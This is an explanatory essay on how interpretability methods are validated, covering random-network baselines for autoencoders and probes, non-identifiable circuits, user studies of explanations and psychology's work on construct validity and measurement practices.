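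The autointerpretability score is therefore useful for checking whether a description fits a feature's activity, but it is not evidence that the model learned the feature. Researchers who claim that a model acquired a concept in training need to show that a random network doesn't produce an equally good one.

### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues tried a different control on real language models. They used a trained model but froze either the encoder or the decoder of the autoencoder at random values. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the model's activity. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

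They used three main tests besides autointerpretability. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it does so. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. For one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

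| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on autointerpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, and that the tests therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

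"Match" is too strong, because the best baseline differs from test to test and no single one does well on all of them. Across two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, a fully random set of directions scored only three percentage points lower on probing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by luck.

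The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction can consist of 0.8 of its random starting point and 0.6 of something the autoencoder learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction would be very strong. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Completely fixed directions of the same kind scored 0.56, so the learned part seems to matter.

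The causal editing score averages two things, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained version scored 0.527. Random and trained features look similar on this test mainly because editing hardly worked with either.

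### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task. A scan measures activity in thousands of places, and the analysis tested each one separately. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look active. Neuroscientists already had corrections for this, but many analyses left them out.

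*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, and demonstrates it on a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its internal activity correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on that activity) also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

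The paper deliberately leaves out any correction for the number of correlations, which it says would probably eliminate them. The correlations are therefore a close parallel to the salmon result. The probe result is different because a dead fish has no information about the photographs, while a random network does have information about the words, since "awful" and "great" still produce different activity in it. The probe detected a real difference, but it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to what BERT had learned.

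A better comparison is therefore with random networks instead of with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on B random networks and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If seven out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test only limits false alarms to the chosen rate, although the paper suggests that no dead salmons can remain after it.

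With 100 random networks, the test changed some familiar conclusions. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is available from the words themselves and passes through random layers intact. The trained network's contribution is therefore measured by how much better it does than the random ones.

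A third experiment shows how the choice of control affects the answer. Earlier researchers had found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activity, which some took as evidence of an internal map of the world. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers after them reduced this to about 38%, and the trained network did clearly better than that by its final layers. Because the control kept the trained embeddings, it tested what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography.

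### When several explanations fit

Random controls and corrections can remove false positives, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a deeper problem, **non-identifiability**, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More data of the same kind can't help choose between them.

Its example is a model with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both all reproduce the model's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no reasonable preference could break it because the two units are interchangeable.

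A different experiment can. If the researcher forces one unit to 1 while X is 0, the outputs are:

| | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the model in each case. Adding such experiments can rule out explanations but never restores one that has already failed. It is obvious which experiments to run in this model, but nobody knows which would be enough in a large network with backup pathways that operate only in some situations. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain, such as "either pathway is sufficient", instead of picking one.

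This helps to explain why Méloux and colleagues found circuits with almost no overlap that performed about equally well. A perfect faithfulness score can therefore also be accurate without supporting the claim people want to make. Relying on a circuit that contains only A could be dangerous for a safety team, because disabling A would leave the behaviour intact.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map of where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. The researcher tests the proposal by copying the activity for one variable from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. On the name-prediction task that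 Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2, they reached 100% accuracy on this test with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

The complicated map had performed the computation that the researcher would have credited to the network. Allowing only simple, linear maps would make it much harder for the map to do this, but a true explanation could then fail the test if the network stores some variables in a more complicated way. Researchers can't use the test score to decide how complicated a map to allow, so they need independent evidence about how networks store information.

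## Experiments with people

Researchers can also test explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. These experiments measure whether people like an explanation or trust the model, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they can find its faults. Good results on one of these measures often don't come with good results on the others, so a quick satisfaction survey can't replace the harder tests.

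### Trust in scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They randomly assigned each person to one of two tools, SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart of the curves shows the model itself. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

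People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But Kaur and colleagues found no significant difference in how reasonable people found the explanations, how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model. With around 50 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences, but charts this wrong should have caused large ones.

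In an earlier part of the study, some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

The scrambled charts are similar to a **placebo explanation**, which looks like an explanation but has no useful information about the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used one in a large experiment on common assumptions about interpretability. Researchers can compare a real explanation with a placebo to separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all. If both raise trust equally, the content did not cause the rise.

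### Predicting the model

A model is simulatable if people can predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation made two classifiers more simulatable. One classified film reviews and the other predicted incomes. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In one of the two tests, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answers. In the other test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of its prediction on the original input.

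Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, from an average of about 71%. Explanations based on similar known cases raised it by 10 points on edited inputs, from about 63%. Some comparisons used overlapping data, and about one of the 20 would pass the usual cutoff by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains, although accuracy fell slightly in several conditions.

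The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a relationship, and a gain of five points for each step in the rating would be useful. The result is a reason not to rely on ratings, but it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

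### Setting the correctness of an explanation

Hase and Bansal could not tell how faithful their explanations were. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled faithfulness by inventing the data and the classifier. Each input was a jagged curve 200 steps long. The simulated AI labelled it A if it contained a particular peak and B if it contained a particular valley. The peak or valley was 30 steps wide and looked much like the random bumps around it, so participants needed a heatmap to find it.

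Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Each of the 200 online participants saw only one kind of heatmap. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
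|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, the highlight was only nine steps out of place, but accuracy was significantly lower than with correct heatmaps. This is unusually direct evidence that faithfulness can matter to users. Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55% overlap. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already close to chance at 70% and had little room to fall.

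Only 23 of the 51 people who saw correct heatmaps predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. Some of the other 11 may have understood it without being able to describe it. But people can learn to use a heatmap without learning the rule behind the decision, so good predictions don't guarantee that they understand the model.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they could predict the labels. Among those with correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although nobody in either group predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly little or not at all when they were incorrect.

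The experiment did not test whether deletion scores or similar measures predict how well people do. Baer and colleagues cite *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, in which Colin, Fel and colleagues used saliency maps to teach people about image classifiers. They found no clear link between such measures and how well people predicted the classifiers' outputs. On some datasets, people made worse predictions with methods that had better scores. The methods' maps also differ in complexity and appearance, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, but it does count against assuming that a better score means a more useful explanation.

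### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answers fluently, which makes the gap between confidence and accuracy more important. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?". The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

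The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The figures better support the conclusion that the explanations made people more confident but not much more accurate. Volunteers sometimes relied on a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

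Because experiments with people are slow, some researchers use another model in their place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in with explanations and another without, and calculates

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

It justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's evaluations of usefulness. Hong and Roth's results suggest that the correlation may not hold in new settings. Explanations improved the predictions of their two language-model judges by about 30 and 15 percentage points on average, compared with two for people. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

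*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also raises the problem that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations. For instance, a capable model might work out the answer itself, and its success would then be little evidence of whether the explanation would help a person.

### Finding faults

An explanation might help people predict a model's ordinary behaviour without revealing that the model relies on something it shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, could detect such faults. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend deploying it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were normal, while others relied on a planted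 cue that had nothing to do with dogs.

Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from SmoothGrad, scores for how much the model used certain concepts (a method called TCAV), or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned only some participants that the model might rely on such a cue. The median ratings were:

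| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. Even with a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. Requiring clear rejection is a sensible standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, since a median rating of 3 is neutral.

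But heatmaps and concept scores did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw them rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. Training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. These ratings are medians on a five-point scale, which are too coarse to show how large the effects were.

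The same paper's tests without people suggest one reason heatmaps did not help more. For dog photographs containing a planted tag, the similarity between SmoothGrad's heatmaps and a map marking only the tag was 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. People can't identify the faulty classifier from a heatmap that marks the tag in both cases.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a computed score to reply that some explanation methods may be effective for finding unknown cues. Such a score can show that explanations of faulty and normal models differ, but it takes an experiment with people to show whether anyone would notice the difference.

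Kaur and colleagues also observed 11 data scientists using SHAP or a GAM on income data with planted problems. For instance, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. One saw the jump, wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. This part of the study had no group without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hindered people in finding the problems.

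None of these experiments tested descriptions of sparse autoencoder features or circuits, so they provide little evidence about whether such descriptions help people predict a model's behavior or find its faults.

### How good the user studies are

Suh and colleagues, among others, found that user studies are uncommon. Many are also poorly designed. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed were not reproducible, did not discuss limitations, and did not include a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, and that most did not reflect real users and applications well.

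Baer and colleagues' experiment was careful, but every participant saw a heatmap. Without a comparison group that saw none, it can't show whether the misplaced heatmaps were useless or actively misleading. Making an experiment realistic is harder than adding such a group, because researchers often have to invent a task to know the right answer. Few people will ever need to classify jagged curves, as the participants did, but this task let the researchers control how correct the heatmaps were more precisely than they could have with a hospital model.

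Sample size is another weakness. Peters and Carman found no justification for the number of participants in 194 of the 220 user studies they reviewed (88%). Baer and colleagues did justify theirs, calculating that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The difference they observed between 85% and 100% overlap was 6.6 points, and the result was inconclusive. Detecting a difference of 4.3 points, half the size they planned for, would take about 200 people per group, because the number needed rises with the square of the precision. Many attribution methods may differ by less than that.

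Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers (68%) drew conclusions that went beyond the people they had studied. They counted a paper if it had even one sentence such as "users prefer" instead of "participants preferred", so some of these papers may only have been loosely worded. More seriously, 107 of the 152 studies aimed only at lay users showed no sign of checking whether participants had a technical background, which is known to affect how people respond to explanations.

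Their finding about sample size is less secure. Among quantitative studies, they found no significant evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (*p* = 0.061), but the relationship became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (*p* = 0.027).

### When plausibility is a goal in itself

Plausibility can still be worth pursuing. Peters and Carman note that many ethical frameworks require AI to be explainable so that people can object to its decisions. A rejected loan applicant can't use a list of ten thousand attribution scores, however accurate, to contest the decision, so an explanation has to give reasons that people recognise.

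*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, by Jessica Hullman and co-authors, argues that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision, such as whether an applicant should try to change part of an application. Many explanations are calculated entirely from the input and the model's prediction, so they contain nothing new for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. They can help real people only by making that information easier to use, which depends on the reader as well as the model.

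A reader of Hullman's post objected that explanations may also be valuable when they make people follow the model less. Suppose an AI counsellor correctly predicts that a student will regret studying physics, and the reason is that the department mistreats women. If the student is told this, she might choose physics anyway, out of indignation. By the counsellor's measure of regret, the explanation made her decision worse, but it gave her information she had a right to weigh for herself. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the stated goal leaves out something people value.

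The example also shows that explanations meant to help people contest decisions should be understandable, but not necessarily convincing. An applicant has the best grounds for appeal when the true reason looks unreasonable. If a lender chose the explanations that people found most sensible, it would tend to filter out those reasons.

A plausibility rating cannot show whether the stated reason is the one the model used. Suppose two lenders each reject an applicant and say, "Your income was too low." One lender's model relied on income, and the other's relied on the applicant's postcode. A person who sees only that sentence has no basis for rating it differently in the two cases, although it is faithful only in the first. The second applicant may spend a year trying to earn more without knowing to object to the use of the postcode.

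## Audits of measures in psychology

The ratings of trust and understanding in these experiments are psychological measures, and they need validation as much as a deletion score does. Psychologists have worked on how to validate such measures since the 1950s. More recently, some have audited how often researchers in their field have evidence that a measure captures what they use it to measure.

### What a test has to show

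The classic standard comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Both had worked with an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests only have to predict an outcome. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as their scores on a block test predict something about their work. But no single outcome can establish whether a test measures anxiety, or whether a metric measures faithfulness.

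In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test called X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If X hardly correlates with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

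Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relationships a **nomological network**. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test gains support when its scores behave as the network predicts. Successful predictions support the test more when they concern very different things than when they concern similar ones. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly.

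They also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Then, leaving aside random error, at least 16% (0.40²) of the variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% (0.60²) of the variation reflects creativity. The true share would be between 36% and 84%.

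A measure first justified by a poor standard can later prove better than that standard. People initially trusted the mercury thermometer because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. They then found that it gave more regular results than touch did, and physicists eventually explained why. This is a good argument for starting with a rough proxy such as deletion, but the thermometer's authority came from the later evidence, which repeated use alone would not have provided.

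*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For example, taller children tend to read better because they are older, but a tape measure doesn't measure reading ability, because teaching a child to read would not change the result. Psychologists still disagree about the theory, and *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for moving away from nomological networks. But under either definition, consistent scores are not enough to show that a test is valid.

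### What published papers reported

Flake, Pek and Hehman, in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research* (2017), examined a random sample of articles from the 2014 volume of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which many psychologists consider the leading journal in its area. The 35 articles they kept used 500 different measures. Of these, 433 were scales, meaning one or more questions whose answers stand for a construct. They looked for evidence in each article's Method section and found that:

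- 53% of the scales came with a citation.
- 40% had no stated source, and the articles' authors said they had created the other 7%.
- Researchers had modified 19% of the scales that came with a citation, so earlier evidence might no longer apply.
- Of the 301 scales with more than one question, 73% came with a figure for Cronbach's alpha, often the only evidence about how well the scale worked.

Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, measures internal consistency, or how closely the answers to a scale's questions correlate. If the answers to all the questions have the same variance, Cronbach's alpha follows the Spearman–Brown formula, with questions in place of ratings and their average correlation as *r*. A longer scale can therefore have a higher alpha without being more valid.

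Suppose a scale has five questions with an average correlation of 0.3. Its alpha is 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 0.68, just below the usual cutoff of 0.70. A researcher then adds five questions from another scale, which also correlate 0.3 with one another but only 0.15 with the first five. The average correlation falls to 0.22, but alpha rises to 0.73 because there are now ten questions. The combined scale passes the cutoff, although the total scores of its two halves correlate at only 0.34 and may measure different things. Flake and colleagues found 22 cases in which researchers had combined scales or items, and in 18 of them alpha was the only justification.

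The audit may have missed evidence that appeared in other parts of the articles, and it did not check whether the scales predicted outcomes. It may also overstate earlier validation, because it counted a citation as a sign of such validation even though the cited paper may contain little.

Other audits had similar results. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) cites a review of emotion research in which 69% of 356 uses of a measure included no reference to earlier research or systematic development. Another review found that 34 of the 43 scales made up of questions in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, appeared to be ad hoc. The problem extends to experimental manipulations, such as attempts to make participants feel powerful or excluded. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* examined 348 manipulations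 from 2017 and found that researchers had created the vast majority for a single study, without validating them first.

### Testing fifteen questionnaires

Missing evidence does not make a measure bad, since researchers may not have reported it. *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* (Hussey and Hughes, 2020) tested the validity of 15 questionnaires using answers that 81,986 people gave on a research website between 2004 and 2007. The questionnaires contained 26 scales, each with data from more than 6,500 people.

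| Test | What it checks | Scales that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Whether answers to the questions go together | 88% |
| Test–retest reliability | Whether people get similar scores later | 100% |
| Factor structure | Whether the answers group as the scale's designers expected | 73% |
| Measurement invariance | Whether the scale works the same way across age groups and genders | 4% |
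| All four | | 4% |

A researcher who checked only internal consistency, as most do, would have accepted 88% of the 26 scales. Only one scale passed every check. It measures need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking.

Measurement invariance needs some explanation, because most of the scales failed it. A simple model of a person's answer to one question is

answer = *a* + *b* × trait + error

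where *a* is the typical answer of someone with an average level of the trait, and *b* is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Suppose *b* is 1 for everyone, but *a* is 3 for men and 3.5 for women because they interpret the question differently. Women will then score half a point higher than men with exactly the same level of the trait. The test checks that the same general model fits both groups, then that *b* is the same in both, and then that *a* is.

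Hussey and Hughes noticed that scales failed most often on the tests that researchers report least. They suggest that the less common tests may be stricter, or that researchers may have improved internal consistency in ways that weakened other qualities. They also warn of v-hacking, which is choosing tests and cutoffs that make a measure look good, and v-ignorance, which is copying the usual tests without considering whether they are the right ones.

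The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack strongly disputed an advance version of the paper in a blog post, *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (Replication Index, 2019). He mainly objected that the statistical model was too simple. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so they may agree both that they are talkative and that they are quiet. Good questionnaires include reversed questions so that this tendency largely cancels out in the total score. But the tendency still distorts the correlations between questions, and a model that ignores it will fit badly even if the total score is a good measure.

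The objection is convincing for the Big Five Inventory, a popular personality questionnaire that supplied five of the 26 scales. In a Replication Index reanalysis, a model without such response styles scored 0.734 on a fit index where 1 is perfect, and a model with them scored 0.953. Schimmack also pointed out that the five scales had passed most of the later invariance checks, including 17 of the 20 checks on *a* and *b* in his table. The scales had failed mainly because the basic model fitted badly in each group. The passes are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because each check measures only how much worse the fit becomes, and the fit was already poor.

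Hussey and Hughes used one simple model for every scale so that they could compare the scales, and because most researchers score scales by adding up the answers. They did not intend a final verdict on any questionnaire. The 4% is the share of scales that passed one set of cutoffs under that model, not an estimate of how many psychological measures are valid. None of the tests compared the scores with behaviour or with other people's ratings. The contrast with 88% still shows that internal consistency is a poor guide to whether a scale will pass the other tests.

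In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that the validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it. In a draft of that article, Schimmack complains that the most widely used scales for self-esteem and well-being date from 1965 and 1984. Hussey and Hughes write that researchers usually keep a scale's original questions and scoring even after later studies have suggested changes, which is a clearer sign of entrenchment than the scale's age.

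### One task with many scores

Behavioural measures can have similar problems. In the competitive reaction time task, the winner of each round blasts the loser with noise. Participants believe they are playing against another person, but there is no opponent and a computer decides who wins. Researchers treat louder or longer blasts as more aggressive. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) called the task the most common laboratory measure of aggressive behaviour and found at least 13 ways of turning the blasts into a score.

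Some researchers used only the first round, because the participant had not yet received any noise to retaliate against. Others averaged all the rounds, multiplied the volume by the logarithm or the square root of the duration, or counted settings of 8 or more on a 10-point scale. These choices can reverse a result. Suppose two players choose the following volumes over four rounds:

| Score | Player A (8, 2, 2, 2) | Player B (4, 5, 5, 5) |
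|---|---|---|
| First round | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Settings of 8 or more | 1 | 0 |

Different scores can rank the same two people differently, with A more aggressive on two of the scores and B on the third. Elson and colleagues applied the published scoring methods to data from three experiments on video games and found that the methods differed greatly in effect sizes and statistical significance, and could give contradictory results on the same data.

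This flexibility makes false findings more likely. If a researcher tried 13 unrelated scores on data with no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% cutoff would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The actual scores overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Elson and colleagues describe a study that calculated four scores, found a significant difference on only one, and reported a "convergence of findings".

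Elson and colleagues accept that most changes to the task were probably made in good faith. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the task's flexibility because it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. For example, researchers studying unprovoked aggression have good reason to use the first round, if they choose it before seeing the data. But Elson and colleagues found that many papers did not explain their choice. Other researchers proposed a standard version in 2008, but only a few had adopted it by 2014. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a scoring method derived from data.

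A standard score would make studies easier to compare, but it would not show what the task measures. Participants may choose loud blasts because they are competitive or want to deter their opponent, so studies that use the same score could all measure the wrong thing.

### Questionable measurement practices

Flake and Fried call decisions like these **questionable measurement practices**, which they define as decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures and so about its conclusions. The term covers deliberate misrepresentation, but also ignorance, carelessness and honest omissions. Readers often can't tell which of these they are looking at, because the paper leaves out the necessary information. A researcher with ten questions can add up the answers in 1,023 ways (2¹⁰ − 1) just by choosing which questions to include. To make such choices visible, Flake and Fried want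 researchers to answer six questions:

1. What is the construct?
2. Why and how did you select the measure?
3. What measure did you use?
4. How did you turn the responses into a score?
5. Did you modify the measure, and if so, how and why?
6. Did you create a measure on the fly?

The first two questions help readers notice the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that measures capture the same thing because they share a name. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* counts more than 280 scales for the severity of depression. The common ones together cover more than 50 symptoms, with little overlap. Flake and Fried cite an analysis in which the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −0.44 to −0.19, depending on which scales researchers had used. The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two measures differ because their names do.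 Measures of grit and of conscientiousness, for instance, correlate at 0.84.

Flake and Fried acknowledge that answering the questions does not make a measure valid, since a paper could accurately describe a bad measure. They put transparency first because nobody can evaluate a measure without knowing what the researchers did.

### How poor methods can spread without bad intentions

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) how poor methods could take over a field even if no researcher ever tried to cheat. They built a computer model of competing laboratories, which works roughly as follows:

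1. Labs test new hypotheses, most of which are false.
2. Each lab puts a certain amount of effort into its studies. More effort produces fewer false positives but also fewer studies.
3. Labs earn credit for publications, above all for new positive results.
4. Old labs close, and successful labs produce new ones that inherit their methods with small random changes.

If *W* is a lab's chance of detecting a true effect and *e* is its effort, the model sets

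false positive rate = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

chance of completing a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

Take a careful lab with an effort of 75 and a careless one with an effort of 1, and let both detect 80% of true effects. Their false positive rates are 5% and 67%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, 1,000 rounds would on average produce:

| | Studies completed | True positives | False positives |
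|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 625 | 50 | 28 |
| Careless lab | 1,000 | 80 | 600 |

The careless lab has 680 positive results to publish and the careful one has 78, so new labs are much more likely to inherit careless methods. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, labs put in less effort over time and false findings became more common. Having labs replicate one another's work, with a penalty for findings that failed to replicate, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

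These results depend on the assumptions that credit follows the number of positive results, journals cannot tell careful work from careless work, new labs copy successful ones, and existing labs do not improve their methods in response to criticism. The model shows that bad methods can spread this way, but not how much this process contributed to psychology's problems.

The labs in the model test hypotheses and do not choose measures, so applying it to interpretability requires a further assumption. A lenient measure could have the same effect as low effort in the model if it makes a new explanation method look better than older ones. Researchers who used it would have more improvements to publish, and their students would learn to use it too, even if none of them believed it was valid. This is plausible because most papers compare their work with existing methods, as Moshkovitz and colleagues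 found. But showing that it happens would require evidence that lenient measures lead to more publications and that other researchers then copy them.

The arithmetic also suggests that making validation faster would not be enough. If being careful took no extra time, the careful lab would also complete 1,000 studies, but it would have only 125 positive results to the careless lab's 680. Most of the careless lab's advantage comes from getting the same credit for false results as for true ones.

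### How far the comparison with interpretability goes

Jacobs and Wallach explicitly applied psychology's ideas to computational measures in general, Salaudeen and colleagues to AI benchmarks, and Tomsett and colleagues to the consistency of saliency metrics. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares theories of validity for tests of abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach because Borsboom's would require evidence that the ability exists inside the model.

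Freiesleben considers whether interpretability could supply that evidence and finds that its results so far mostly concern narrow skills or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Before researchers could use a circuit to show that a model can reason, they would need a valid way to judge the circuit.

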